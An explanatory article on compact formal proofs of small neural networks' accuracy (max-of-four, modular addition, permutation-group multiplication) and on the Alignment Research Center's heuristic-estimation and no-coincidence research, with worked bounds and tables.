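Researchers often test an explanation by ablation, which means overwriting the parts of the network that should be unimportant if the explanation is right, perhaps with zeros, and checking whether the network still works. When Gross and colleagues removed the effect of position on attention, average accuracy went from 0.9992 to 0.9993. That is good evidence that position doesn't matter, but it concerns an altered network. To prove something about the original, they set the unexplained parts to the values that would do the most harm. If the right answer still scores highest, the original network must also give that answer, because the actual values can't do more harm.

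This gives useless bounds if used carelessly. In the worst case, attention would ignore the maximum and the network would always be wrong. An explanation of how the network works helps by limiting how bad the worst case can be.

For example, numbers well below the maximum get so little attention that it hardly matters which numbers they are. In the network the team studied most closely, the maximum typically gives its own score a lead of at least 7 points. A smaller number could typically shift the scores toward a wrong answer by about 43 points if it got all the attention. A number one below the maximum gets about a third of the maximum's weight, which reduces the shift to 13 points, still enough to overturn the lead. A number three below the maximum can shift the scores by only about 1 point.

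The program therefore uses a minimum gap, usually between 1 and 5. It treats every number at least that far below the maximum as if it were the most harmful one in that range. If any other number is closer to the maximum than the gap, the program counts the input as wrong. This rule alone makes it count about 6.9% of inputs as wrong. Finding good gaps can take a lot of computation, but the search isn't part of the proof, which only has to list the gaps and check that they work.

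#### The mean plus difference trick

Worst cases can also contradict each other, as they did with interval bounds. Suppose a program needs a lower limit on f(x, y) + g(y, z), and the two functions have these values:

| | y = 1 | y = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| f when x = 1 | 10 | 0 |
| f when x = 2 | 12 | 4 |
| g when z = 1 | 1 | 11 |
| g when z = 2 | 2 | 13 |

The true minimum of the sum is 11. Adding the smallest value of f to the smallest value of g gives 0 + 1 = 1, which is lower because f is 0 only when y = 2 and g is 1 only when y = 1.

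The values of f depend much more on y than on x, so the program first averages f over x. The averages are 11 for y = 1 and 2 for y = 2. Adding the smallest g in each column gives 12 and 13, so the average plus g is at least 12. No value of f is more than 2 below its column's average, so the sum is at least 12 − 2 = 10, which is close to the true minimum.

This calculation uses at most two of x, y and z at a time, so with 64 values for each, it needs tables of only 4,096 entries instead of all 262,144 combinations. The bound is valid for any f and g, but it is tight only if f varies little with x.

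In the network, x can be the last number, y a wrong answer and z the maximum. Then f is the contribution of the direct route and g is the contribution of copying. The direct route favours large answers by roughly the same amount whatever the last number is, so the averages capture most of its contribution. The sub-cubic proof establishes an average accuracy of 70.2% with this trick and only 34.9% without it. Both versions take about 2²¹ (two million) operations.

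#### Replacing a table with a row and a column

Some versions also simplify the 64 × 64 attention table. A singular value decomposition splits a table into a sum of simpler ones, each the product of one column and one row. In the most closely studied network, the first of these has a size of about 7,440 and the second less than 15, so a single column and a single row, 128 numbers in all, reproduce the table almost perfectly. The column is nearly constant and the row rises steadily, so larger numbers get more attention whatever the last number is, and a program can use this interpretation in the proof's calculations.

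The program uses the first product exactly and assumes the worst case for the remainder. This reduces the proved accuracy only slightly, to 67.5%, or to 61.0% if the program also simplifies the direct table. The methods that bound the remainders with the least computation lower the proved accuracy to about 28%, because worst-case errors compound when matrices are multiplied.

### Do shorter proofs contain more understanding?

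Gross and colleagues argue that short proofs both require and provide understanding. To test this, they measured understanding using a proof's unexplained dimensionality, which is roughly how many separate numbers the proof has to look up because the explanation doesn't predict them. Brute force treats the network as an arbitrary table with 64 scores for each of 64⁴ inputs, or 2³⁰ numbers in total. The cubic proof needs only the 12,800 entries in the five tables, or about 2¹⁴.

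| Proof | Operations | Unexplained dimensions | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 2³⁰ | 99.9% |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 2¹⁴ | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 2¹³ | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic without the mean plus difference trick | 2²¹ | 2¹³ | 34.9% |
| Simplified attention table | 2²² | 2¹² | 67.5% |
| Simplified attention and direct tables | 2²¹ | 2¹³ | 61.0% |
| The same with the cheapest error bounds | 2²¹ | 2¹³ | 28.3% |

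Across the 102 proof strategies they tried, shorter proofs tended to have fewer unexplained dimensions. They call this correlation suggestive, which seems fair. Part of it follows from the definition, since looking up more numbers takes more operations. The figure of 2³⁰ reflects how much brute force has to enumerate, not how much is unknown about the network, which has only 8,320 weights. The pattern is also hard to see among the shortest proofs. Compared with the plain sub-cubic proof, simplifying the attention table halves the unexplained dimensions but doubles the number of operations (both figures are rounded to powers of two).

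There is better evidence that accurate explanations improve the bounds. The claim that one row and one column describe the attention table fits some of the 151 networks more closely than others. Among proofs of the same kind and length, the bounds were tighter for the networks it fits well. Fit quality accounted for 41% of the variation in the bounds for the method with the clearest trend, and for 22% to 42% in the variants with longer lists.

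Across all the proofs together, however, those that use more understanding have worse bounds. Gross and colleagues explain this as a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within each group reverses when the groups are combined. They used understanding to compress the proof, and compression loses detail unless the explanation is perfect.

The team couldn't shorten the work on the copying table, and every version of C still multiplies it out in full. They attribute the difficulty partly to not understanding how the network copies 64 different numbers through internal vectors that have only 32 entries. They did learn from one proof that the direct route can't depend much on the last number, because replacing every row of the direct table with the average row hardly changed the bound. But they acknowledge that none of the proofs led to a qualitatively new insight.

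Only part of the saving came from interpretability. The cubic proof is four million times shorter than the brute-force one, mostly because of a theorem about attention that holds for any weights. Interpreting the trained weights then shortened the proof by a further factor of 16, but lowered the proved accuracy by 25 percentage points. This second factor grows with the size of the problem. For lists of ten numbers from 0 to 127, the sub-cubic proof is about 128 times shorter than the cubic one, but its accuracy bound is 62.2% rather than 88.2%.

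Gross and colleagues chose the simplest setting in which they could test the idea. The networks have one attention layer and no MLP layers, the layers of ReLU or similar units that ordinary transformers also contain. In the main experiment, brute force was possible and gave a better bound than any other proof. Brute force is infeasible for the variant with 20 numbers, but a short loop of code could still find the largest number without error.

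### Proof length as a test of an explanation

When several explanations of a network pass the usual tests, as with the small XOR network, compact proofs provide another way to compare them. Researchers can turn each explanation into a program C and check which program gives the tightest bound for a given number of operations.

*Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) uses criteria from the philosophy of science to compare this test with three other approaches to interpretability. The paper considers the test promising because it rewards both accuracy and simplicity. The bound is loose if an explanation leaves out something important, and the proof is long if it includes every detail. Jaburi isn't a neutral judge, having written the final text of one of the proofs in the original study. The paper adds that nobody yet knows how to get informative bounds for much larger models.

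A short proof with a tight bound shows that the explanation captures most of what determines the network's accuracy. But a loose bound may mean that the explanation is poor, or only that nobody has found a good way to bound what the explanation leaves out. When Gross and colleagues simplified the direct table and bounded what was left using singular values alone, they could prove an accuracy of only 0.0003%. Using a better inequality for the same remainder raised this to 63%, with no change to the explanation.

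The test also doesn't measure understanding that isn't needed to prove the theorem. For example, before the exponential step, attention in these networks rises almost linearly with the size of the number. The proofs don't use this fact about how the networks work, so a researcher who cared only about the score would have no reason to look for it.

Another obstacle is that people have had to write the paper argument by hand for each kind of network and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026), which Gross co-authored, outlines a general recipe. It starts from a crosscoder, a tool trained to describe a network's activations at many layers using one shared list of features. The proof bounds how far the network's activations can differ from this description at each layer, and then how far the description's final output is from the right answer. The resulting bounds are vacuous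 for a complete language model, even a small one that writes simple stories.

Although the proof failed, it showed that much of the error came from several crosscoder features acting on the same unit. The researchers therefore trained new crosscoders with a penalty for this. When they kept only the strongest feature at each unit in one layer, this preserved 63% of the performance that the full description recovered, compared with 10% for an ordinary crosscoder.

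The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that funded the original study, calls provable guarantees for large networks "unworkable as a long-term goal" in *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, but values the work as a starting point for alternatives. Gross and colleagues leave the question open. They attribute the difficulties with proofs to difficulties in understanding networks, so they expect the proofs to scale if interpretability does. But better interpretability would not be enough if part of what a large network computes has no short description, and they suspect that this is often true of the way small errors cancel out.

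## Proofs for networks that learned modular addition and group multiplication

The networks that find the largest of four numbers have no ReLU layer, and such a layer makes short proofs harder to write. When a network multiplies by two tables of weights in a row, a proof can combine the tables in advance, as Gross and colleagues did. A ReLU between the two multiplications prevents this, because the input determines which units are on. In two later studies, Gross and coauthors proved bounds for networks that have a ReLU layer and learned an exact mathematical operation.

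### Addition on a circle

In *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained a small transformer to add modulo 59. This works like a clock with 59 hours, so 40 + 30 gives 70 − 59 = 11. The network receives the numbers a and b as arbitrary symbols and scores each of the 59 possible answers. The researchers fixed the attention so that a and b always count equally, which leaves a layer of 512 ReLU units as the only nonlinear part. After training on 80% of the 3,481 possible pairs, the network answered every pair correctly.

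Earlier studies had found that networks trained on this task place each number a on a circle, at the point (cos ka, sin ka), where k is a whole multiple of 2π/59. Adding two numbers then corresponds to adding their angles, and a full turn returns to the same point. The network that Yip and colleagues examined most closely uses four circles, with k equal to 12, 18, 21 and 22 times 2π/59.

On each circle, the attention layer averages the points for a and b. The first coordinate of the average is

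(cos ka + cos kb)/2 = cos(k(a − b)/2) · cos(k(a + b)/2),

and the second is the same except that it ends in sin(k(a + b)/2). The average therefore lies in the direction k(a + b)/2, or directly opposite, which is half the angle that represents the sum. To pick out the right answer, the network needs a score for each c that is proportional to cos(k(a + b − c)), since this is largest when c is the sum. So the ReLU layer has to double the angle. Researchers had confirmed that it does by running it on every input, without working out how.

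One circle would hardly separate the answers, because the cosine is 1 for the right answer and 0.994 for the closest wrong one. With four equally weighted circles, the right answer would score 4 and every wrong answer would score at most 1.9.

### Units as rectangles under a curve

Nearly every unit responds mainly to one circle. Yip and colleagues describe each unit by an angle φ. Its output is proportional to

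max(0, cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)),

and it adds this output to the score for c with a weight proportional to cos(kc + 2φ). The angle in the weight is almost exactly twice the angle in the output, and the angles of the different units are spread all the way round the circle.

For each circle, the score for c is therefore a sum of values of a single function,

h(φ) = max(0, cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)) · cos(kc + 2φ),

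each multiplied by a number that depends on the size of the unit's weights. If we treat that number as a width, each unit contributes the area of a rectangle of height h(φ), and the rectangles together approximate the area under the curve. (The factor cos(k(a − b)/2) scales all the scores from one circle equally. When it is negative it reverses the sign of the first cosine, but the area stays the same.)

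The exact area is easy to find. Let θ = φ + k(a + b)/2. The function repeats after a full turn, so this shift doesn't change its integral, which becomes

∫ max(0, cos θ) · cos(2θ − k(a + b − c)) dθ, for θ from −π to π.

Expanding the second cosine gives one term with cos 2θ and one with sin 2θ. The sine term cancels between θ and −θ. The other leaves cos(k(a + b − c)) times the integral of cos θ · cos 2θ from −π/2 to π/2, which is 2/3. The area is therefore

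(2/3) · cos(k(a + b − c)),

exactly the kind of score the network needs. Estimating an integral with rectangles is a standard numerical method called quadrature, and mathematicians know how to bound its error.

### The error bound

The slope of h is never more than 2 in size. At a distance d from a unit's angle, the curve can therefore differ from the top of that unit's rectangle by at most 2d. For a rectangle of width w centred on its angle, adding up these differences gives an error of at most w²/2. For the whole circle, the error is at most

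½ · (w₁² + w₂² + … + wₙ²),

which is 2π²/n for n equal rectangles.

This formula doesn't contain the inputs a and b or the answer c. Changing them changes the curve but never makes it steeper than 2, and the trained weights fix the widths. One pass through the units therefore bounds the error for all 59³ = 205,379 combinations of a, b and c, in time proportional to the number of units.

The actual proof writes max(0, x) as x/2 + |x|/2 and bounds only the |x|/2 part, because the x/2 part integrates to zero. With |x|, the curve repeats every half turn, so the proof can fold the two halves of the circle together and use narrower rectangles. It also adds an allowance for units whose output angle isn't exactly twice the input angle.

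Yip and colleagues divide the error by the average size of the exact integral. On this scale, always estimating the integral as zero would give an error of 1, so any bound below 1 is informative.

| Circle (multiple of 2π/59) | 12 | 18 | 21 | 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual relative error | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Proved bound | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.48 |

The bounds are 11 to 16 times larger than the actual errors. One reason is that the proof assumes the curve climbs or falls at its maximum slope everywhere and that no errors cancel. Errors often do partly cancel, because the curve is above the rectangle on one side of the unit's angle and below it on the other.

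The rectangles are also unevenly spaced. For the first circle, the gaps between neighbouring angles average 0.054 with a standard deviation of 0.049. The rectangles' widths don't match these gaps, so when the proof lays the rectangles side by side, some end up away from their angles. With 128 equal and evenly spaced rectangles, the same argument would give a bound of about 0.09. Yip and colleagues would prefer to centre each rectangle on its own angle and account for the resulting overlaps and gaps, which partly cancel, but they don't know how to do this efficiently.

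These bounds are too loose to prove that the network's answers are right. In the favourable case a = b, if the four circles again have equal weight, the bounds allow each score to be off by about 1.4, so the right answer could score as little as 2.6 and a wrong one as much as 3.3. The proof also leaves out parts of the network, including the x/2 half of each ReLU and the smaller contributions that bypass the layer. It shows that the main part of the layer approximates a particular integral on every input, but not that the network adds correctly.

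One effect omitted so far is that most units also respond weakly to a circle with twice the frequency. This adds a term proportional to −cos(k(a − b)) · cos(k(a + b − c)), which favours the right answer just when a and b lie nearly opposite each other on the original circle. The original circle contributes almost nothing in those cases, because the average of a and b is close to its centre. As a result of the added term, the network's actual scores fit the plain formula cos(k(a + b − c)) better than the formula with the extra factor.

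Yip and colleagues trained 151 networks from different random starting points to see how common this structure is. In 100 of them, each unit's input and output weights had the same main frequency, and in another 27, fewer than ten units had mismatched frequencies. Among the 100, the angle-doubling rule held closely on every circle in 78 networks, and the angles were roughly evenly spaced in 54. These 100 networks had 358 circles in total. For 295 of those, the actual errors were below 0.1, and the median proved bound was 47% of the error from always estimating zero. The integral therefore describes most of the networks, and the proof is informative in nearly all cases where it applies.

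### Multiplying rearrangements

The second study, *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024), proved results about the final answers of complete networks. The networks were trained to multiply elements of a finite group. A group is a set, such as the integers modulo 59 under addition, with an operation that combines any two elements into a third and can always be undone. The study's main example is S₅, the 120 ways of rearranging five objects, where the product of x and y means doing y first and then x. Unlike in addition, swapping x and y can change the result.

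Each of the 100 networks has a single layer of 128 ReLU units and was trained on 40% of the 14,400 pairs (x, y). Each unit adds a number that depends on x to one that depends on y and applies the ReLU, and the result raises or lowers the scores of the 120 possible answers.

The weights represent the five positions as five evenly spaced points in four-dimensional space, much as the corners of a tetrahedron are four evenly spaced points in ordinary space. Each rearrangement of the positions moves the points onto one another. The weights also define a direction in this space, and each point has a height along that direction.

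There is a unit for every pair of positions i and j, or several that together act as one. It tests whether the product moves the object at j to i:

- The rearrangement y moves the object from j to some intermediate position.
- For the object to end up at i, x must then move it there, so it must start from the one position that x sends to i.
- The unit subtracts the height of the first of these positions from the height of the second, and the ReLU removes negative results.

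If the product moves j to i, the two positions are the same and the unit outputs 0. If the unit outputs a positive number, it lowers the score of every answer that moves j to i, relative to the other answers.

Suppose positions 1 to 5 have heights 1 to 5, y swaps positions 1 and 2, and x swaps positions 2 and 3. The product moves 1 to 3, 2 to 1 and 3 to 2. One wrong answer leaves everything in place, so it moves 2 to 2. For this pair, y sends position 2 to position 1, which has height 1, and x sends position 3, which has height 3, to position 2. The unit for the pair therefore outputs 2, which counts against the wrong answer.

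The right answer never receives such a penalty, because all five of its height differences are 0. For any other answer, the five differences still add up to 0, since each height is added once and subtracted once. If the heights are all different, some of the differences are non-zero, so at least one is positive and causes a penalty.

This takes 5² = 25 units. Each trained network combines several such circuits, some of which use other sets of points. A set of ten points needs 100 units. This difference explains why networks learn some representations of S₅ much more often than others of the same dimension, which had puzzled earlier researchers. The common ones need fewer points, and therefore fewer units.

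### From the circuit to a guarantee

The penalties depend only on how an answer differs from the right one, and not on x and y separately. An ideal network of this kind therefore prefers the right answer by the same margin on all 14,400 pairs. The program that computes the accuracy bound uses this symmetry in four steps:

1. It builds an idealised network from a description that assigns each unit to a set of points, and checks that the description has the required structure.
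2. It runs the idealised network on one pair, which is enough to find its margin on every pair.
3. For each pair, it bounds how far the real network's scores can be from the idealised ones, using the differences between their weights.
4. It counts the pairs for which the margin is greater than this distance. On those pairs the real network must also be right.

The running time grows with the square of the number of group elements, while the time for brute force grows with the cube. For S₅, the program took 0.75 seconds on average and brute force took 2.20 seconds. This roughly threefold speedup is small in practice, but it would increase with the size of the group.

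Wu and colleagues proved an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of the 100 networks. The average bound was 50.4%, but most bounds were close to either 100% or 0%. The actual average accuracy, found by brute force, was 100%. The team also tried to bound the loss, which depends on how much probability the network assigns to the right answer, but got no meaningful result.

### What the failed proofs revealed

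Researchers had already proposed two explanations of networks trained on S₅. In 2023 Chughtai and colleagues proposed that the networks represent x and y as matrices and multiply them, but they didn't explain how the ReLU units carry out the multiplication. In 2024 Stander and colleagues argued that the networks use a different algorithm, based on cosets, which are sets of rearrangements such as all those that move j to i. They observed that a unit's two inputs cancel when the product belongs to a particular coset.

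Wu and colleagues turned the coset explanation into a program that computes a lower bound on accuracy, but the bound was 0% in every experiment. The explanation correctly describes when a unit's inputs cancel, but it doesn't determine how large the unit's output is otherwise. The inputs might nearly cancel for many other products, and then the unit would hardly help to rule out wrong answers. The program had to assume the worst case for everything the explanation didn't specify. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they may have been more pessimistic than necessary, but in this case they could identify what the explanation lacked.

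Ordinary experiments had not exposed the gap. Stander and colleagues altered their networks in several ways and got the results they expected. For example, reversing the sign of the numbers from x alone reduced accuracy to 0%, but reversing the signs for both x and y did no harm. Wu and colleagues repeated these experiments on networks that add modulo 53, which can't use the coset algorithm because 53 is prime, so the group has no suitable subsets. Every alteration changed the results in the same direction as before, so the experiments couldn't distinguish the coset algorithm from a different one.

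Poor bounds also led Wu and colleagues to discover that 45 of the 100 networks didn't fit the new explanation, in one or both of two ways. In some, the heights differ between units, so the margin is not the same for every pair. These networks tend to have a higher loss and larger weights, which suggests that training reached an inferior solution. In others, some pairs of positions have no unit at all. Wu and colleagues speculate that these networks approximate the full sum with only some of its terms, much as the addition networks approximate an integral.

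These 45 networks also answer correctly, but nobody has fully explained how. The observations of both earlier groups hold for them too, so those observations alone can't explain their accuracy. For the 55 networks that fit the description, the average bound was 91.7%.

The description fits other groups less well. It failed for 48% of the networks trained on S₄, the rearrangements of four objects, and for 78% of those trained on A₅, a group of 60 rearrangements of five objects. Missing pairs were more common in groups that need many points relative to their size.

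### Later work

Gross told Filan that the steps for bounding the distance between a real network and an idealised one were the same in all three studies, including the one on finding the largest of four numbers. The idealised networks had little in common on the surface. Yip and colleagues call their approach highly labour-intensive and say it needs automated tools to be practical.

Gross sees the same principle in both proofs, which find differences between inputs that don't matter and treat the inputs as a single case. Gross expects something similar in language, where a network should treat synonyms alike, but this is still a conjecture. The crosscoder proof in *Interactions between crosscoder features* gives vacuous bounds for a complete language model but informative ones for individual MLP layers.

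No comparable proof exists for a large model. According to *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026), proofs based on interpretability still work only on small models, and so does a related method that uses verifiers to search for circuits. A circuit is a part of a network that does a particular job. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses the verifier method to look for circuits that provably agree with the full network throughout a region of inputs. Like other proofs of equivalence, this doesn't establish that the circuit or the network computes a specified function.

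In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) compared circuits with exact specifications. The first network has about 8,000 weights and learned to choose the quotation mark or bracket that matches an earlier one. Each task has only 128 inputs, so running the network on all of them shows whether it chooses correctly. A solver also proved that the choice stays the same if each number in the network's final internal state changes by up to 0.01, which running the network could not prove because that range contains infinitely many states.

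Somani then proved the same properties for quotation marks in a model the size of GPT-2, on 1,280 fixed prompts. This proof applies to a modified model in which a short program replaces the relevant part of the attention. Brackets require the same algorithm with different symbols, but the only circuit Somani found that was always right for them included all 144 of the model's attention heads.

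## Why small unexplained errors spoil proofs, and estimates that replace proof

The difference between a network and an explanation of it can be tiny but very hard to bound. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* identifies this as a key obstacle to proofs about larger networks. It calls errors "structureless" when they come from parts of the computation with no known pattern. Worst-case bounds on these errors compound when one part of a network feeds into the next.

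### A small error with a large bound

The clearest example is the attention table in the network that finds the largest of four numbers. One row and one column describe that table almost perfectly. But the table is the product of four matrices of weights, and the shortest proofs avoid multiplying them out. Gross and colleagues therefore separated the simplest patterns from each matrix and treated the rest as error. A proof must then bound how much this error can favour one number over another, which is the largest difference between two entries in the same row of the error table.

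In the network they studied most closely, that difference is 1.85. Raising a number by 1 raises its attention score by about 7 on the same scale, so the error is at most about a quarter of that increase. The bounds they could prove depended heavily on the method.

| Matrices multiplied out first | How the proof bounds the result | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| All four | Exact calculation | 1.85 |
| All four | Largest singular value of the product | 10.7 |
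| Some | Differences within rows | 5.67 |
| None | Largest singular value of each matrix | 43 |
| None | Differences within rows | 97 |
| None | Sum of the squared entries of each matrix | 2,732 |

A bound of 43 equals about six steps between neighbouring numbers, and a bound of 2,732 equals about 390. The numbers only run from 0 to 63, so a proof that used the larger bound couldn't even show that 63 gets more attention than 0.

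The largest singular value of a matrix is the most it can stretch any vector. For the four leftover matrices, these values are about 4, 1.4, 1.4 and 4, which multiply to about 30. But the product of the matrices themselves stretches no vector by more than 7.6. To reach 30, the vector that each matrix stretches most would have to come out in exactly the direction that the next matrix stretches most. The real directions don't line up, but nobody can tell this from these four values alone.

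### Ten thousand small errors

Suppose a unit adds up 10,000 errors, each either +ε or −ε. If the signs are independent coin flips, the product of two different errors averages 0, so the average square of the sum is 10,000ε². The sum is therefore typically about 100ε, and it exceeds 500ε less than once in a million cases. A proof that uses no information about the signs has to allow for a sum of 10,000ε.

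We can find the total error on a single input by adding up the individual errors. But these errors usually change with the input, and a compact proof has to cover all inputs without a separate sum for each.

The gap between the worst-case error and the typical error grows with each layer. Suppose each layer has 10,000 units with weights of ±1/100, a scale at which random signals stay about the same size from one layer to the next. If the incoming errors have size ε and random signs, the error in each unit of the next layer is typically 100ε/100 = ε. The worst case is 10,000ε/100 = 100ε. A proof that bounds each unit separately multiplies its bound by 100 at every layer, so after three layers the bound is a million times the typical error, which is still near ε. ReLU units don't prevent this, because they can pass an error on at full size.

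Tracking the length of the whole list of errors (the square root of the sum of their squares) gives a much tighter bound. A large square matrix of random weights on this scale stretches no vector by much more than a factor of 2, so the length starts at 100ε and is at most about 800ε after three layers. No single unit's error can exceed this length, so the bound is 800 times too large instead of a million.

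But finding the largest singular value of such a matrix takes about a trillion operations, compared with 100 million to read its entries. Gross and colleagues know of only one bound that is faster to compute and holds for every matrix. It uses the squared entries, and here it again gives a factor of 100 per layer.

### Is this obstacle fundamental?

These observations suggest an argument that compact proofs will never work for large networks:

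1. Trained weights contain detail that has no pattern, so a short explanation has to leave it out.
2. The resulting errors mostly cancel, but there is often no short proof that they do.
3. Without such a proof, a worst-case bound has to let the errors add up, and in a large network the total exceeds any margin the network has.
4. Therefore compact worst-case proofs fail at scale.

The first premise is plausible, since training starts from random numbers and nothing pushes it to remove randomness that doesn't affect the loss. But detail that looks random may not be. The entries of the four leftover matrices follow a bell curve quite closely, yet when Gross and colleagues replaced them with random numbers from the same distribution, the largest difference within a row was about 1.31, with a standard deviation of 0.13. The real value, 1.85, is about four standard deviations higher. The errors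 are larger where the numbers are larger, perhaps because a large maximum usually exceeds the second-largest number by more, so noise there does less harm. Similarly, nobody could explain the ReLU layer in the modular addition networks until Yip and colleagues recognised that it approximates an integral.

Even a short description of the weights wouldn't necessarily help. AlphaZero, a program that learned board games without human examples, is an extreme case. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* points out that a short program and a random seed are in principle enough to reproduce it. But a proof that used this description would have to repeat the whole training run, which would produce the same weights and still no bound on their errors.

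Perhaps training could remove the detail, but the evidence from these networks is only indirect. The bounds were tighter for networks that fitted the explanation better, but nobody had trained them to fit it. In deep networks, shrinking the detail may not be enough. In the three-layer example, it would have to shrink a millionfold to make up for the unit-by-unit bound. Removing it completely would solve the problem, if the network can work without it.

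The second premise covers two situations. In the first, the errors don't cancel on every input. For example, if the total error is a sum of 10,000 terms ±ε·xᵢ and each xᵢ can be anything from −1 to 1, then some input matches every sign and the error is 10,000ε. Cancellation on every input can't be proved here because it is false, and only a statement about average inputs could be true. In the second, the errors cancel on every allowed input, and the question is how long the proof has to be.

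The attention table is weak evidence that short proofs don't exist, because multiplying out its four leftover matrices gives the exact answer in about 260,000 multiplications. Matrices can't be multiplied out this way across a ReLU layer. Gross and colleagues speculate that there is no short explanation. Some true properties of ReLU networks probably have no short proof, but no theorem shows that the cancellation of errors in trained networks is one of them.

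The third premise depends on the method of proof. Multiplying out only some of the matrices reduced the bound from 97 to 5.67 without any new insight into the leftover detail. Nobody knows whether similar reductions are possible at every layer of a deep network. The argument therefore gives good reason to expect trouble with large networks, especially for proofs that bound each part separately, but it doesn't establish that every compact proof must fail.

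### The presumption of independence

The Alignment Research Center's response is to give up proof and calculate a best guess instead. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, start from a rule that mathematicians already use informally. If we have estimates for the probabilities of two events A and B, and know nothing about how the events relate, we estimate

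P(A and B) ≈ P(A)·P(B),

and revise the estimate if we later notice a connection. For numerical quantities X and Y the rule is E[XY] ≈ E[X]·E[Y]. Applied to the 10,000 errors, it sets the average product of any two different errors to 0, which gives a typical sum of 100ε. This doesn't require a proof that the signs are unrelated, only that nobody has pointed out a relation.

The main example is twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by 2. A random number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" are independent, there should be about N/(ln N)² pairs up to N, and infinitely many in total. This estimate requires no deep knowledge of primes, whereas a proof would have to rule out every hidden pattern in the primes that could make the conclusion false.

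Such an estimate can be wrong by chance. For example, it gives about one pair of twin primes between 10,000 and 10,100, but there are four. It can also be wrong because of a connection that nobody has noticed. The same reasoning gives a probability of 1 that there are infinitely many pairs of primes x and x + 1, but one of the two numbers is always even, so the only pair is 2 and 3. For twin primes, x + 2 is odd whenever x is, which makes pairs more likely, and all the known corrections together raise the estimate by about 30%.

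Christiano and colleagues want a program that does this kind of reasoning, which they call a heuristic estimator. A proof checker takes a statement and a proposed proof, and it gives no verdict unless the proof is valid. A heuristic estimator takes a quantity and any number of arguments about it, and it always returns a number. They list six properties it should have:

- Its estimate of a constant is that constant.
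- Its estimate of a sum is the sum of its estimates.
- It respects proofs, so that a proof of X ≥ 0 can keep its estimate of X from being negative.
- Irrelevant arguments don't change its estimates.
- Repeating or reordering arguments doesn't change them either.
- It presumes independence when no argument connects two quantities.

Simple candidates fail, such as taking the midpoint of the best proved bounds. Let A and B be complicated quantities that each equal 0 or 1, about which nobody can prove anything more. The midpoint rule estimates AB, A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B) at ½ each, so the estimates add up to 2, but the products themselves always add up to 1. In 2022 Christiano and colleagues knew of no estimator with all six properties. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) explores a further requirement, that an estimator should not be able to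 predict its own errors.

They deliberately did not require that a valid new argument always improve the estimate. That property would be attractive, but they expect even a good estimator to violate it sometimes. A new proof can't worsen a proved bound, because anyone who has two bounds can keep the tighter one.

### The no-coincidence conjecture

Presuming independence is reasonable only if, whenever independence fails, there is a cause that somebody could point out. The mathematician Timothy Gowers proposed, as a general principle, that an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason. The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025) turns this principle into a precise conjecture about reversible circuits, which are built from gates that never map two different inputs to the same output.

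Let C be a reversible circuit that takes 3n bits to 3n bits. Let P(C) be the property that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. There are 2²ⁿ inputs that end in n zeros, and if the circuit behaves like a random rearrangement of its inputs, each of them has a 2⁻ⁿ chance of producing such an output. The chance that none does is about

(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ).

For n = 10 that is roughly 10⁻⁴⁴⁵, so a circuit with the property should have it for a reason. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns n final zeros into n final ones.

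The conjecture is that some checking program V, whose running time is polynomial in the size of its input, meets two conditions:

- For every circuit C with property P(C), there is a piece of advice π, of length polynomial in the size of C, such that V accepts C and π.
- For 99% of random reversible circuits, V accepts no advice at all.

With 100% in place of 99%, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most researchers think is false. The weaker version allows V to accept some circuits that don't have the property. For example, a circuit that leaves its first n bits alone and scrambles the other 2n without any pattern has about a 1/e, or 37%, chance of having the property. V has to accept every such circuit that has it, and the only structure V can use as a reason is that the first n bits don't change. Because all circuits of this kind share that structure, V will also accept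 many that lack the property. V's acceptance therefore shows that the property is no longer surprising but doesn't prove that it holds.

Nobody has proved or refuted the conjecture. The Alignment Research Center thinks that the conjecture, if true, probably can't be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, and that a refutation might lead the organisation to change its research direction. In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025), Dunbar and Aaronson state a version for random neural networks and are agnostic about whether it is true.

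### Estimating a random network's average output

In May 2026 this programme produced an algorithm that works well on one class of networks. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. The networks are multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which consist only of layers like the ReLU layers described earlier. Their weights and inputs are random numbers drawn from a bell curve, as weights are before training. The algorithm estimates the average output of one particular network from its weights.

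The obvious way to estimate a network's average output is to run it on random inputs and average the results, which is called sampling. Reaching a typical error of ε takes about 1/ε² runs. In a network with n units per layer, each run takes about n² operations, so the total number of operations grows as n²/ε².

Wu and colleagues don't run the network at all. They describe the distribution of the activations at each layer by its cumulants. The first-order cumulants are the averages of the units, and the second-order ones are their variances and covariances. Cumulants of third and higher order measure how the distribution differs from a bell curve, and for an exact bell curve they are all zero. The algorithm picks a maximum order K and carries the cumulants forward:

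1. At the input, every variance is 1 and all the other cumulants are 0.
2. Multiplying by weights changes the cumulants in a way that the algorithm can calculate exactly. For instance, the average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages.
3. At a ReLU, the algorithm calculates the new cumulants approximately from the old ones with a series expansion.
4. At the output, it returns the first-order cumulants, which are the estimated averages.

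A small case shows why the third step works. If a ReLU's input follows a bell curve with average 0 and variance 1, its average output is 1/√(2π), or about 0.40. For two such units whose inputs have covariance c, the covariance of the outputs is

c/4 + c²/(4π) + smaller terms.

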